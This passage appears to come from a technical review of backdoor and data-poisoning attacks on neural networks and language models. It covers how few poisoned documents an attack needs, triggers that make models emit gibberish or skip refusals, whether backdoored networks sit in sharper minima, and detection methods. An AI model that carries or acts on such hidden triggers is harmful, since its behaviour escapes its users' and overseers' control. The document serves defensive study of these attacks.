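Language models offer a harder test because their training sets are so large that an attacker could control only a tiny share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260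 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They judged a perplexity increase of 50 after the trigger to be a noticeable breakdown.

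The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, yet the attack was about equally effective on both. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training across model sizes, especially with 500 documents.

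The same pattern held in other settings. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family of language models and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

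Li and Liu's MNIST results fit this surprisingly well once the percentages are turned into numbers of images. With 80 triggered images, the ASR was 1.0% in a training set of 4,000 and 7.0% in one of 8,000. With 160, it was 96.3% and 98.9%. (Their smallest training set, with 2,000 images, didn't fit the pattern. There 160 triggered images gave an ASR of only 3.0%.)

Li and Liu's formula suggests a reason. The number of steps needed to learn the trigger is proportional to n/p, and a single pass through the data in batches of a fixed size takes a number of steps proportional to n. Doubling the clean data therefore doubles both the steps needed and the steps available, so whether the model learns the trigger depends only on p. This argument is rough because Li and Liu analysed a small network that used all its data at every step, and batch sizes and learning rates change as language models get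 larger. Manoj and Blum's formula also leaves out the amount of clean data, but it includes the VC dimension, which tends to grow with the size of the model. Souly and colleagues saw no such growth in the number of poisoned documents needed, so the formula probably greatly overestimates how much poison a real attack requires.

The attack worked consistently above a threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. This is hard to reconcile with unlucky convergence, which would probably make the backdoor appear with some random seeds and not others, or become rarer as the ratio of clean to poisoned data grew. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

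There is also some direct evidence that language models fit poisoned examples especially closely. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a backdoor into 12 copies of a small language model, Phi-4-mini-instruct. They then prompted each copy with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collected 510 outputs. The outputs reproduced poisoned training examples more precisely than clean ones, and often included the trigger.

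### Which of the backdoored weights

A backdoor can be made without training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin created backdoors by editing the weights of trained networks. Many different settings of the weights can contain the same backdoor, and the data can favor the backdoor without determining which of these settings training reaches. In the two-weight example, (1, 2) and (1, 200) both fit the poisoned examples perfectly, but lowering w₂ by 2 removes the backdoor from the first and makes almost no difference to the second.

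The weights that training starts from also matter. Li and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor and discarded the 20% of training images that looked most suspicious. A new network trained from scratch on the rest had an ASR of 11.2%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Fine-tuning all the layers of the backdoored network on the same images left its ASR at 99.1%. The remaining images gave too little incentive for a new network to learn the backdoor, but training on them didn't remove it from a network that already had it.

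Models with the same ASR can also differ in how long their backdoors last. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia models on several mixtures of clean and poisoned batches until the ASR was close to 100%, then continued training on clean text. The ASR declined slowly in each model, but at different rates. One model's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

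## Sharpness, generalisation and what a backdoored model has learned

Many different sets of weights can carry the same backdoor, so calling a backdoored minimum "bad" requires a way to rank minima that fit the training data equally well. Researchers usually rank them by sharpness, a practice from work on ordinary networks, where many people expected flat minima to do better on new data. The evidence for that expectation is mixed, and the expectation is harder to apply to a backdoor, because doing well on new data can mean different things when some of the data carry a trigger.

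### Why flat minima looked better

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that networks in flat minima generalise better. Keskar and colleagues returned to the idea in 2017 with experiments on the batch size in SGD. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) recount in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* that small batches in these experiments led to flat minima, while large batches led to sharp ones that did worse on new data.

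In the usual intuition, the test loss is the training loss moved slightly sideways, because training and test images are different samples from the same source and the weights that suit them best differ a little. Suppose the training loss is ½λs² at a distance s from its minimum, and the test loss is the same curve moved by 0.1. The trained weights then have a test loss of ½λ × 0.01, which is 0.5 if the curvature λ is 100 and 0.005 if it is 1.

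A related argument is that weights in a flat minimum need fewer digits, which leaves the network less room to store chance patterns in the training data. For example, to keep the loss within 0.005 of its minimum, a weight has to be accurate to 0.01 if the curvature is 100, but only to 0.1 if the curvature is 1.

The sideways picture assumes that the shift is about equally large for both minima and that the curve keeps its shape. This is plausible for new images from the same source, but much less so for triggered images with their correct labels restored. In the earlier illustration, restoring the labels raised the loss on those images from 0.01 to 6.9, so the curve itself changed instead of moving slightly sideways.

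### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the rescaling of ReLU layers described earlier to show that common measures of sharpness can change enormously while the network's outputs stay exactly the same.

Take a network with one input x, one ReLU unit and the output b × max(0, ax). Train it to output 1 when x is 1. If a is positive, the squared error is (ab − 1)², the toy loss from earlier, with minima wherever ab = 1. The Hessian at any of these minima is

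| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2b² | 2 |
| b | 2 | 2a² |

and its eigenvalues are 0 and 2(a² + b²). At (1, 1) the larger eigenvalue is 4. At (10, 0.1) it is about 200, although both networks compute max(0, x). Adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.01 in the first network and to 1 in the second.

The same thing happens in larger networks. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α divides the first layer's part of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the next layer's part by α². Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, choosing α can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue as large as you like, provided the original Hessian isn't zero. So every such minimum that generalises well has arbitrarily sharp counterparts that generalise equally well.

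Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness as the size of the connected region where the error stays roughly constant. In the toy example, the weights with a loss below some small ε form a strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip narrows as a grows, but its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the region is infinitely large for every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with nonzero layers, so this definition has the opposite problem of making them all equally flat.

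The objection applies to backdoors because rescaling also leaves the outputs on triggered inputs unchanged. An attacker who hands over trained weights can make the minimum sharper without affecting the ASR, and a defender can make it flatter without removing the backdoor. In the toy example, moving from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) cuts the top eigenvalue by a factor of 50 but would leave any backdoor unchanged. (Rescaling can't flatten it further than this example's minimum top eigenvalue of 4.) Reaching a flatter point is therefore not enough to remove a backdoor, and a defence that works by flattening the minimum must also change what the network computes.

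### Measuring sharpness relative to the weights

One solution is to let each weight move in proportion to its size. Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in the loss when each weight θᵢ may change by at most ρ|θᵢ|, for some fraction ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the worst change at (1, 1) gives (1.1, 1.1), and the worst change at (10, 0.1) gives (11, 0.11). The product of the weights is 1.21 in both cases, so the loss is 0.044 in both. Tan and colleagues made this kind of correction before comparing their clean and backdoored networks.

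Other researchers build in the correction differently. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) describes the network by the products of the weights along its paths from input to output. The toy network has one such path, v = ab, and the curvature of the loss (v − 1)² with respect to v is the same at every point on the original curve. Taleghani and colleagues use relative flatness, which multiplies the curvature of each block of weights by the size of those weights. For the output weight b, this is b² × 2a², which equals 2 at every minimum.

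These corrections deal with only one symmetry, and Dinh and colleagues' objection is broader. A program could store a weight as u and use u³ in the network. A 10% increase in u would then increase the weight used by about 33%, and the adaptive sharpness would be different for an identical network. In practice, people compare networks that store their weights in the same way, so layer rescaling is the more serious worry.

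### Does flatness still predict generalisation?

Even in two-layer ReLU networks, whether flat solutions generalise depends on the data and the architecture. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed this in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In some settings, they proved that the flattest solutions generalise. In others, some of the flattest solutions didn't generalise, and neither did the networks produced by training methods that seek flatness. In a third kind of setting, some of the flattest solutions didn't generalise but those training methods still found solutions that did, so something other than flatness must have been responsible.

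Taleghani and colleagues tested relative flatness on image classifiers. They started with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained 84 versions of it on CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and random seed. For each version they compared the flatness score of the last layer with the gap between validation loss and training loss. The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean that sharper networks always had larger gaps. It was 0.44 for another architecture, DenseNet-121, and only 0.12 for VGG-16, where sharpness was almost no help in predicting how well a network generalised.

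The correlation also depends on which networks one compares. In another experiment, Taleghani and colleagues trained networks with four ways of altering the training images, 20 runs for each. Sharper networks tended to have larger gaps within every group, but the pattern could reverse between groups. Networks trained on unaltered images were the flattest on average, with a sharpness score of 2.5, but had the largest gap and the lowest test accuracy, 73.5%. Networks trained with random crops and flips had a sharpness score of 4.3 and a test accuracy of 82.1%.

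*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), a study of how the amount of data changes the loss landscape, supports the same conclusion. Small datasets gave large, flat minima that generalised badly, and more data gave smaller minima that generalised better. This makes sense, because each extra example is another condition that the weights must satisfy. Backdoored and clean networks are also trained on different data, so if the backdoored network is sharper, the reason may be that it has more to fit. That alone wouldn't make it a worse solution.

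Wrong labels are another possible reason. Taleghani and colleagues gave random labels to 10%, 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the networks reached sharper minima as the share rose. A backdoor attack usually adds wrong labels too, but a network can fit these with one simple rule instead of memorising each image. A useful control would be a network trained with the same number of randomly wrong labels and no trigger.

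There is a further complication in the last layer. For a single image, Taleghani and colleagues derive the trace of that layer's Hessian as

‖φ‖² × Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ is the average input to the layer and pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 if the network is undecided and about 0.02 if it gives one class a probability of 0.99. So a backdoored network that is sure of its answer on a triggered image has very little last-layer curvature there. The formula also doesn't contain the image's label. For the last layer, the poisoned loss and the corrected loss therefore have exactly the same curvature, even though they were 0.01 and 0.70 in the earlier table. If someone measures a difference in sharpness between those two losses at the same weights, it must involve the earlier layers.

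### Flatness in fine-tuned language models

The most recent evidence on language models comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). The study used models that Baseten, where all three work, fine-tuned on four of its customers' tasks. Sharpness measures have known failures, for which they cite Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) among others. They tried to avoid these failures by comparing only models with the same starting weights, data and fine-tuning method.

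O'Neill and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian from the average squared size of the gradient for sampled tokens, which takes much less computation than second derivatives. They then scored 224 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the customers' tasks. Within each matched group, models with lower validation loss tended to score higher, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. Flatness predicted scores less well in every group, and in one group the sharper models scored higher. Among pairs of models with almost identical losses, the flatter model scored higher 57% to 77% of the time, so flatness may have a small effect.

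Their results before fine-tuning show how a sharpness correlation can mislead. Across nine base models, flatter models scored higher, and the correlation between sharpness and score was −0.90, stronger than the one between loss and score. But the larger models were also flatter, and correcting for size shrank the sharpness correlation to about −0.15.

Flatter models did seem to keep more of their general ability. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those about format. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each of the four tasks with two optimisers, AdamW and the newer Muon. The Muon models were flatter by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8 and scored higher on IFEval for every task, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the customers' own tasks, the two groups did equally well. Across these eight models, the correlation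 between sharpness and IFEval score was −0.71, but the sample is small and the models also differ in optimiser. In a separate experiment with longer training, sharper models did slightly worse on IFEval but better on the task they had trained on.

This may count against the idea that flattening removes backdoors. The models had the general ability before fine-tuning, and the new data mostly didn't exercise it. The same is true of a backdoor when a defender fine-tunes on clean data. If flatter fine-tuned models keep more of what they had, they might keep the backdoor as well. This is only a guess, because O'Neill and colleagues didn't test any backdoors, but it is at least as natural a reading of their results as the view that flatter models lose the backdoor.

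### Bad minima made on purpose

There is a clearer link between sharpness and bad generalisation when the network really does fail on ordinary data. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, went looking for minima that fit the training set perfectly and did badly on everything else. They trained networks to minimise

(1 − β) × mean of −log p over the training set + β × mean of −log(1 − p) over extra images

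where p is the probability of the correct label. The first part rewards correct answers on the training set, and the second rewards wrong answers on extra images from the same source. This looks like the poisoned training loss, and Huang and colleagues call it poisoning, but it isn't a backdoor attack. The extra images carry no trigger, so nothing tells the network which images to get wrong except the images themselves.

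Huang and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with 531,000 extra images. Test accuracy was 97.1% with ordinary training and 28.2% with the altered loss, although both networks started from the same weights and classified every training image correctly. The bad minimum was much sharper. They rescaled the network's filters to a standard size before comparing sharpness, which deals with the rescaling objection.

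An experiment on a simpler dataset, a two-dimensional spiral where the boundary between the classes can be drawn, shows why. The good network kept its boundary well away from the training points. In the bad network, many training points sat on small islands or narrow peninsulas of their own class, surrounded by the other class. A small change to the weights moves the boundary slightly, and these points are so close to it that many are then misclassified.

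Huang and colleagues asked why ordinary training avoids such minima, even though they found some close to every point they checked along the path of SGD. They attributed this to the volume of the basins around the minima. They defined a basin as the nearby weights with a loss below 0.1, measured how far it extended from the minimum in 3,000 random directions, and estimated its volume from those distances. On SVHN, the good basins were larger than the bad ones by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. A small difference in width can produce a ratio this large when a network has many weights. If one basin is 10% narrower than another in every direction and the network has 270,000 weights, the ratio of their volumes is 0.9 to the power of 270,000, or about 1 in 10^12,354.

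The volume of a minimum's basin probably affects generalisation more than the choice of optimiser does. Huang and colleagues trained a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 with 13 different methods, two of which didn't use gradients. All 13 resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model with about as many weights as a small ResNet-18. The linear model fit the training set but reached only 49% on test images.

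The mechanism behind these bad minima doesn't carry over easily to backdoored networks. Huang and colleagues' networks had to misclassify ordinary images scattered among the training images, which forced the decision boundary to twist around individual points. A backdoored network needs different answers only where the trigger is present, so it can keep a wide margin around its clean images and put the triggered ones far inside the attacker's class.

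The volume argument also depends on which data is used to measure the loss. On poisoned data with changed labels, a clean solution has a high loss, so it isn't in a low-loss basin, however large its basin would be on clean data. On clean data alone, both clean and backdoored solutions fit, and volume may help explain why a network trained from scratch rarely ends up with a given backdoor. But volume describes where a random search would land, while a defender who fine-tunes a backdoored network starts from weights that already contain the backdoor.

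### What the trigger costs

How well a backdoored network generalises depends on whether new triggered images are scored against the attacker's labels or the correct ones. Take the BadNets network that Karim and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, and suppose 10% of new images carry the trigger. Under the attacker's labels, the backdoored network would be right on 93.7% of all the new images and the benign network on 85.7%. Under the correct labels, the backdoored network would drop to 83.7%, and the benign one would stay near 95% if the trigger doesn't confuse it. Given the flat-minima hypothesis, one would expect the backdoored network to be flat on the poisoned loss, because it generalises better than the benign network under the attacker's labels.

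Most of the time, though, people care about accuracy on clean images. Karim and colleagues report it for many attacks on four image collections. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Averaging over their attacks gives:

| Dataset | Usual poison rate | Benign network | Backdoored, average | Backdoored, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 95.2% | 91.7% | 88.3–94.1% |
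| GTSRB | 10% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 95.9–98.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5% | 62.6% | 60.2% | 59.2–60.8% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 77.1% | 74.5% | 74.0–75.1% |

Backdoored networks are usually a few percentage points less accurate than benign ones. On CIFAR-10, the drop was smallest for Blend, at about one point. Blend mixes a faint second image into the picture. On GTSRB, one backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the benign one, at 98.12% against 97.87%, but the difference is probably noise. The Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet figures cover only attacks that succeeded almost every time.

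These poisoning rates are also high. Tan and colleagues' two networks, one of them trained with 1% poison, had the same clean accuracy. If a network can have a working backdoor without a measurable loss of clean accuracy, the drops in accuracy in the table may come from the amount of poison rather than from the backdoor. In any case, they are much smaller than the fall from 97.1% to 28.2% in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

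### Smooth around the trigger

*Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that the network's decisions are stable around triggered images. Some researchers had expected them to be fragile, because a picture of a dog with a small trigger is almost identical to a picture of a dog, so the region where the network answers "cat" might be a thin sliver inside the dog region.

They added random noise to an image 250 times and recorded how the network classified each copy. If pₖ is the share of copies that it put in class k, their measure is

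W = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

W is zero if every copy gets the same class. It is 0.5 if 200 copies go to one class and 50 to another, and 2.3 if the copies spread evenly over ten classes. A low W means the decisions around the image are smooth.

With small amounts of noise, W was much lower for images with a working trigger than for clean images. A pattern that the network hadn't trained on made no such difference. W tended to be lower the better the backdoor worked, with a correlation of −0.77 over 17 cases on CIFAR-10 and −0.58 over 79 cases on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. When the trigger is present, the network apparently relies little on the rest of the image, so noise there rarely matters.

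Grosse and colleagues stopped training their CIFAR-10 networks early to avoid overfitting, when clean accuracy was only about 60% but the trigger already worked more than 99% of the time. Clean images would be close to a decision boundary in such a network with or without a backdoor. The Fashion-MNIST networks are better evidence because their clean accuracy was about 90%.

Smoothness can also occur without poisoning. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches a trained network for a small pattern that makes it assign every image to the same class. It found such patterns in clean networks as well as backdoored ones, and the decisions around images with these patterns were just as smooth. Smoothness seems to occur with any pattern that reliably makes a network choose one class.

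None of this measures flatness in the sense of the flat-minima hypothesis. W is measured by changing the input with the weights fixed, whereas sharpness is measured by changing the weights with the inputs fixed. The toy ReLU network computes the same function at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), so it responds identically to input noise at both points, but its top eigenvalue is 50 times larger at the second. A network can therefore have very smooth decisions around triggered images and still sit in a sharp minimum.

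Confidence provides a looser connection. The model usually gives an image deep inside the attacker's class a probability close to 1, and by Taleghani and colleagues' formula the loss on that image then has little curvature in the last layer. If that holds for the rest of the network too, the loss on triggered images with the attacker's labels should be fairly flat. Any extra sharpness in a backdoored model would then have to come from clean images or from triggered images with their correct labels.

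## Measurements of curvature in backdoored models

In 2023, Karim and colleagues conjectured that a backdoored model sits in a sharper minimum than a benign model, where the Hessian has a larger top eigenvalue and a larger trace. They argued that this happens because the backdoored model has to learn two data distributions, one clean and one poisoned. In 2024, Karim and colleagues restated the claim as an observation and added a theorem to support it.

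### The numbers

The main measurements come from PreActResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. Karim and colleagues trained copies of it on CIFAR-10 under several attacks, mostly with 10% of the images poisoned. They then estimated the Hessian from a single batch of 200 images, using a modified version of a program called PyHessian. For the benign network, Karim and colleagues give a largest eigenvalue of 20.1. The backdoored networks were far above that:

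| Attack | Largest eigenvalue | Multiple of the benign value | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 | 29 | 6,625.8 |
| Blend | 715.5 | 36 | 7,598.3 |
| TrojanNet | 616.3 | 31 | 8,046.4 |
| Dynamic (trigger varies with the image) | 564.2 | 28 | 7,108.5 |

Models backdoored with four other attacks had largest eigenvalues between 514.1 and 717.6. A step of length s in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λs², so a step of 0.1 in the sharpest direction would raise the loss by 2.9 for the BadNets model and by 0.1 for the benign one. The same step in a random direction would raise the loss by only about 0.000003, because a trace of 6,625.8 spread over 11 million weights gives an average curvature of about 0.0006. If these figures are right, the backdoored network's loss curves sharply in a tiny share of directions and is almost flat in the rest.

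Karim and colleagues also tracked the largest eigenvalue during training for a benign network and for networks backdoored by four attacks. The gap between the benign and backdoored networks was small at first and became large after about 100 epochs, when clean accuracy and ASR were close to their final values. The learning rate schedule may explain some of the timing, because the rate in their main set-up falls by a factor of ten every 100 epochs, and a smaller rate lets any network settle where the curvature is higher. The schedule wouldn't explain why the benign network, trained the same way, stayed flatter. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the loss on triggered images was already almost zero after two epochs for most attacks, so a working backdoor may not be enough to produce the gap.

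They report the same pattern for traffic signs and for five deeper architectures on CIFAR-10. They also examined a ResNet34 on 12 classes of ImageNet, but those plots compare backdoored models before and after purification, so we can't tell how sharp a benign model would have been.

Karim and colleagues planted a BadNets backdoor while penalising curvature during training. As they raised the penalty weight from 0 to 0.5, the ASR fell from 100% to 76.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.7%. The penalty made the backdoor harder to learn but did not prevent it. A penalty on large weights also hindered the backdoor in the simpler models of Cinà and colleagues, so the effect may not be specific to curvature.

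### What the theorem proves

The theorem uses Lipschitz constants. The gradient of a loss is L-Lipschitz if, for any two settings of the weights,

‖∇ℓ(θ₁) − ∇ℓ(θ₂)‖ ≤ L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

If the gradient of a loss is L-Lipschitz, it never changes by more than L per unit of distance, so the curvature never exceeds L. Let L_c be the constant for the loss on clean images and L_b the constant for the loss on triggered images with their correct labels. The theorem of Karim and colleagues states that the gradient of the overall loss is L_b-Lipschitz and that L_c is smaller than L_b. They conclude that a backdoored model tends to be sharper than a benign one.

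That conclusion doesn't follow, because L is an upper limit. For example, L_b could be 600 because the loss is very steep in some remote region of the weights, even if the curvature where training stops is 5.

The constants also describe loss functions over a whole region of weights, which can contain both the benign and the backdoored network. The benign network has the same upper limit when measured on the same mixture of clean and triggered images. The theorem thus compares two sets of images rather than the two sets of weights that the claim is about.

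The limit is also loose. The overall loss is an average, so its constant is at most (1 − r)L_c + rL_b, where r is the share of triggered images. With r = 0.1, L_c = 20 and L_b = 600, this upper bound is 78.

Karim and colleagues give a verbal argument for the remaining step, the inequality between L_c and L_b. They start from the backdoored weights θ₁ and move a short distance to θ₂. They argue that this move disables the backdoor because a small group of weights is far more sensitive to the trigger than the others. The gradient on triggered images with correct labels is large before the move and small after it, while the gradient on clean images barely changes.

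Suppose all of this is true, and that over a distance of 1 the clean gradient changes by 1 and the triggered gradient by 5. Then L_c is at least 1 and L_b is at least 5. But the clean gradient might change by 8 per unit elsewhere, and L_b might be only 6, so L_c could still be larger than L_b. Karim and colleagues add that the inequality holds for the smallest possible constants, but those depend on every pair of weight settings, and the argument covers only one kind of pair.

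The argument also assumes that a small change to the weights disables the backdoor, which is close to what the theory is supposed to explain. This may be true of many ordinary backdoors, but it wasn't true along the line Pham and colleagues tested between their specially trained model and its fine-tuned version, where the attack success rate stayed high throughout.

### Which images and which labels

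The two papers print identical curvature values for BadNets, Blend, TrojanNet and Dynamic, but they describe the measurement differently. In 2023 Karim and colleagues said they computed the loss on the clean training set because their practical interest was in the model's performance on clean data. The 2024 appendix describes the loss on all training samples, including triggered ones, with correct labels. The first is the clean loss and the second is the corrected loss, so the same numbers could be the curvature of both only by coincidence.

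Karim and colleagues judge the model's stability on correctly labelled data because they see the anomaly in a backdoor attack as the pairing of a triggered image with the wrong label. This is a reasonable way to assess how far a backdoored model is from a robust one. But the backdoored model was not trained to minimise this loss, and the Hessian at a point where the loss still slopes doesn't describe the sharpness of a minimum.

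The choice of label also changes the Hessian itself. Neither paper works this out, but it follows from the standard formula for cross-entropy. Let fₖ be the network's score for class k and pₖ the probability it computes from the scores. Let yₖ be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. For one image,

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²fₖ

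The first term doesn't depend on the label, and it is large when the scores respond strongly to the weights and the network is undecided between classes. The second term is the curvature of the scores, weighted by the prediction errors pₖ − yₖ. If the network gives the label a probability of 0.99, these errors are at most 0.01 in size and the second term nearly vanishes. On a triggered image with its correct label restored, the error is close to +1 for the attacker's class and close to −1 for the correct class, so the second term can be large.

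Replacing the attacker's label t with the correct label y changes the Hessian for that image by exactly

∇²f_t − ∇²f_y

and changes the Hessian of the whole training loss by r times the average of this difference over the triggered images. The weights and the images are the same in both cases.

The toy ReLU network from earlier shows how large the effect can be. Let its output ab be the log-odds in favour of the attacker's label on a triggered input, and set a = b = 2. The network then gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.982. The eigenvalues are:

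| Label on the triggered input | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's | 0.123 | 0.018 | 0.141 |
| Correct | 1.123 | −0.982 | 0.141 |

Restoring the correct label without changing the network multiplies the largest eigenvalue by nine. It also produces a strongly negative eigenvalue, so the loss curves downwards in that direction, which cannot happen at a minimum.

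The trace stays the same, and not only in this example. If you change one weight of a ReLU network and hold the others fixed, every score changes linearly until some unit switches on or off. Each score's second derivative with respect to any single weight is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the second term adds nothing to the trace. Most modern image networks, including PreActResNet18, also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values by their mean and spread. The result still holds if the network uses stored averages, but not if it recomputes the mean and spread from the batch being measured.

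This partly supports Karim and colleagues' results. Contradicted labels could have inflated their largest eigenvalues, but with stored averages they couldn't have inflated the traces, which are 11 to 13 times as large, so something else would have to explain the size of the traces.

The largest eigenvalue was also high for their two clean-label attacks, which contradict no labels. It was 717.6 for CLB and 514.1 for SIG, in the same range as for the attacks that change labels. If wrong labels were the whole explanation, these eigenvalues should have been much closer to the benign model's.

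### Clean and triggered images measured separately

Wu and colleagues measured curvature separately on clean and poisoned images. Their set-up was otherwise similar to that of Karim and colleagues. They used PyHessian on PreAct-ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, but measured curvature on 1,024 images instead of 200. For most attacks, they found that the loss on clean images was relatively flat around the backdoored model. The exception was WaNet, which slightly warps the image. Its largest eigenvalue was 176.2, which they describe as very sharp.

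This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 description of the measurements by Karim and colleagues. If their values came only from clean images, even their flattest backdoored model, at 514.1, was about three times as sharp as the model that Wu and colleagues singled out as unusually sharp on clean images. If they also used correctly labelled triggered images, the two studies measured different losses, and their results need not agree.

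Wu and colleagues found that the sharpness of the loss on triggered images depended on the attack. Some attacks, such as SIG with its wave pattern, use the same trigger on every image, and for three of these the loss was even flatter than on clean images. This fits the previous section's reasoning about confidence, because both terms of the Hessian are small when the model confidently gives the attacker's label. The loss was very sharp for WaNet and two other attacks whose triggers vary with the image. A model that has to recognise a different pattern in each image presumably needs a more delicate rule.

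BadNets breaks this pattern, because its trigger is a fixed patch and yet its loss on triggered images was very sharp. Wu and colleagues suggest that the trigger excites a strong path through the network, which makes some layers very sensitive. Another of their results offers a second possible reason. In their training runs, the loss on BadNets images fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, and they suspect that random changes to the training images, which are a routine part of training, interfere with such a small patch. If the model remained unsure about some triggered images, the first term of the Hessian would be large for those images. (Li and colleagues found that BadNets was among the quickest attacks to learn, so this probably depends on details of the training.)

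Wu and colleagues compare attacks only with one another, not with a benign network, so "relatively flat" could still mean sharper than benign. Tan and colleagues did compare backdoored and benign networks on clean images. Their factor of 1.7 is far below 26 to 36, though they used less poison and a different measure.

Wu and colleagues warn that it makes no sense to measure sharpness on poisoned data for a model that a defence has already treated, since the model is no longer at a minimum of the loss on that data. For the same reason, it makes no sense to measure the sharpness of the corrected loss at a backdoored model.

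Researchers could settle this with fairly little compute by training several benign and several backdoored networks on the same schedule, then computing each network's Hessian on clean images, on triggered images with the attacker's labels, and on the same triggered images with the correct labels. Without that comparison, the best reading of the evidence is that some backdoored networks are sharper than benign ones on some losses. The figure of about 30 times comes from one research group, and it's unclear which loss it describes.

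### Sensitivity in chosen directions

The Hessian describes the effect of arbitrarily small changes to the weights. Other researchers have studied larger changes and searched for the direction that most harms the model's performance.

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) perturbed the neurons of trained networks in the ways that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks misclassified clean images more easily than benign ones did, and tended to give them the attacker's label. Wu and Wang's method prunes the neurons most sensitive to these changes, which requires a few clean images but no knowledge of the trigger. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the method pruned 328 neurons from a network with a SIG backdoor when 5% of the training data was poisoned and 466 when 10% was, so the backdoor seems to affect more neurons when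 there is more poison.

This kind of sensitivity can exist where the Hessian on clean data is zero. Suppose a unit detects the trigger and feeds into the attacker's class with a weight of 100. On a clean image its input is −0.05, so the ReLU outputs zero. Raising the unit's bias by 0.04 leaves it off, so the loss stays the same, and every derivative of the loss with respect to the bias is zero. Raising the bias by 0.1 instead switches the unit on and adds 5 to the attacker's score. If there are two classes and the network had given the correct one a probability of 0.99, its loss on the image rises from 0.01 to 0.92 and it now predicts the attacker's class. The flat clean losses that Wu and colleagues measured are therefore compatible with the fragility that Wu and Wang found.

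Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIBE*, built a detector for language classifiers on the same idea. They were after backdoors whose trigger is a style of writing or a type of sentence structure, which a defender can't easily reconstruct by searching for suspicious words. The detector ignores the trigger and tests the weights:

1. Take a few ordinary texts from one class and pick another class as the suspected target.
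2. Change the attention weights in one layer, by a limited fraction of their size, until the model assigns those texts to the target.
3. Give the altered model other texts from the original class, and record by how much the target's score exceeds or falls short of the best other score.
4. Compute the entropy of these differences. Low entropy means that the change affected all the texts in much the same way, as if it had switched on a ready-made rule.
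5. Repeat for every pair of classes, and call the model backdoored if the lowest entropy is below a fixed threshold.

The rescaling objection is weaker here than against a raw Hessian because the changes are proportional to the weights. Zeng and colleagues tested the detector on 1,544 backdoored and 960 benign models based on BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models. For backdoors that work on texts from any class, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms, was above 0.95 out of 1. The detector was less reliable for weaker backdoors, catching about 80% of the models when less poison lowered the ASR to 82%.

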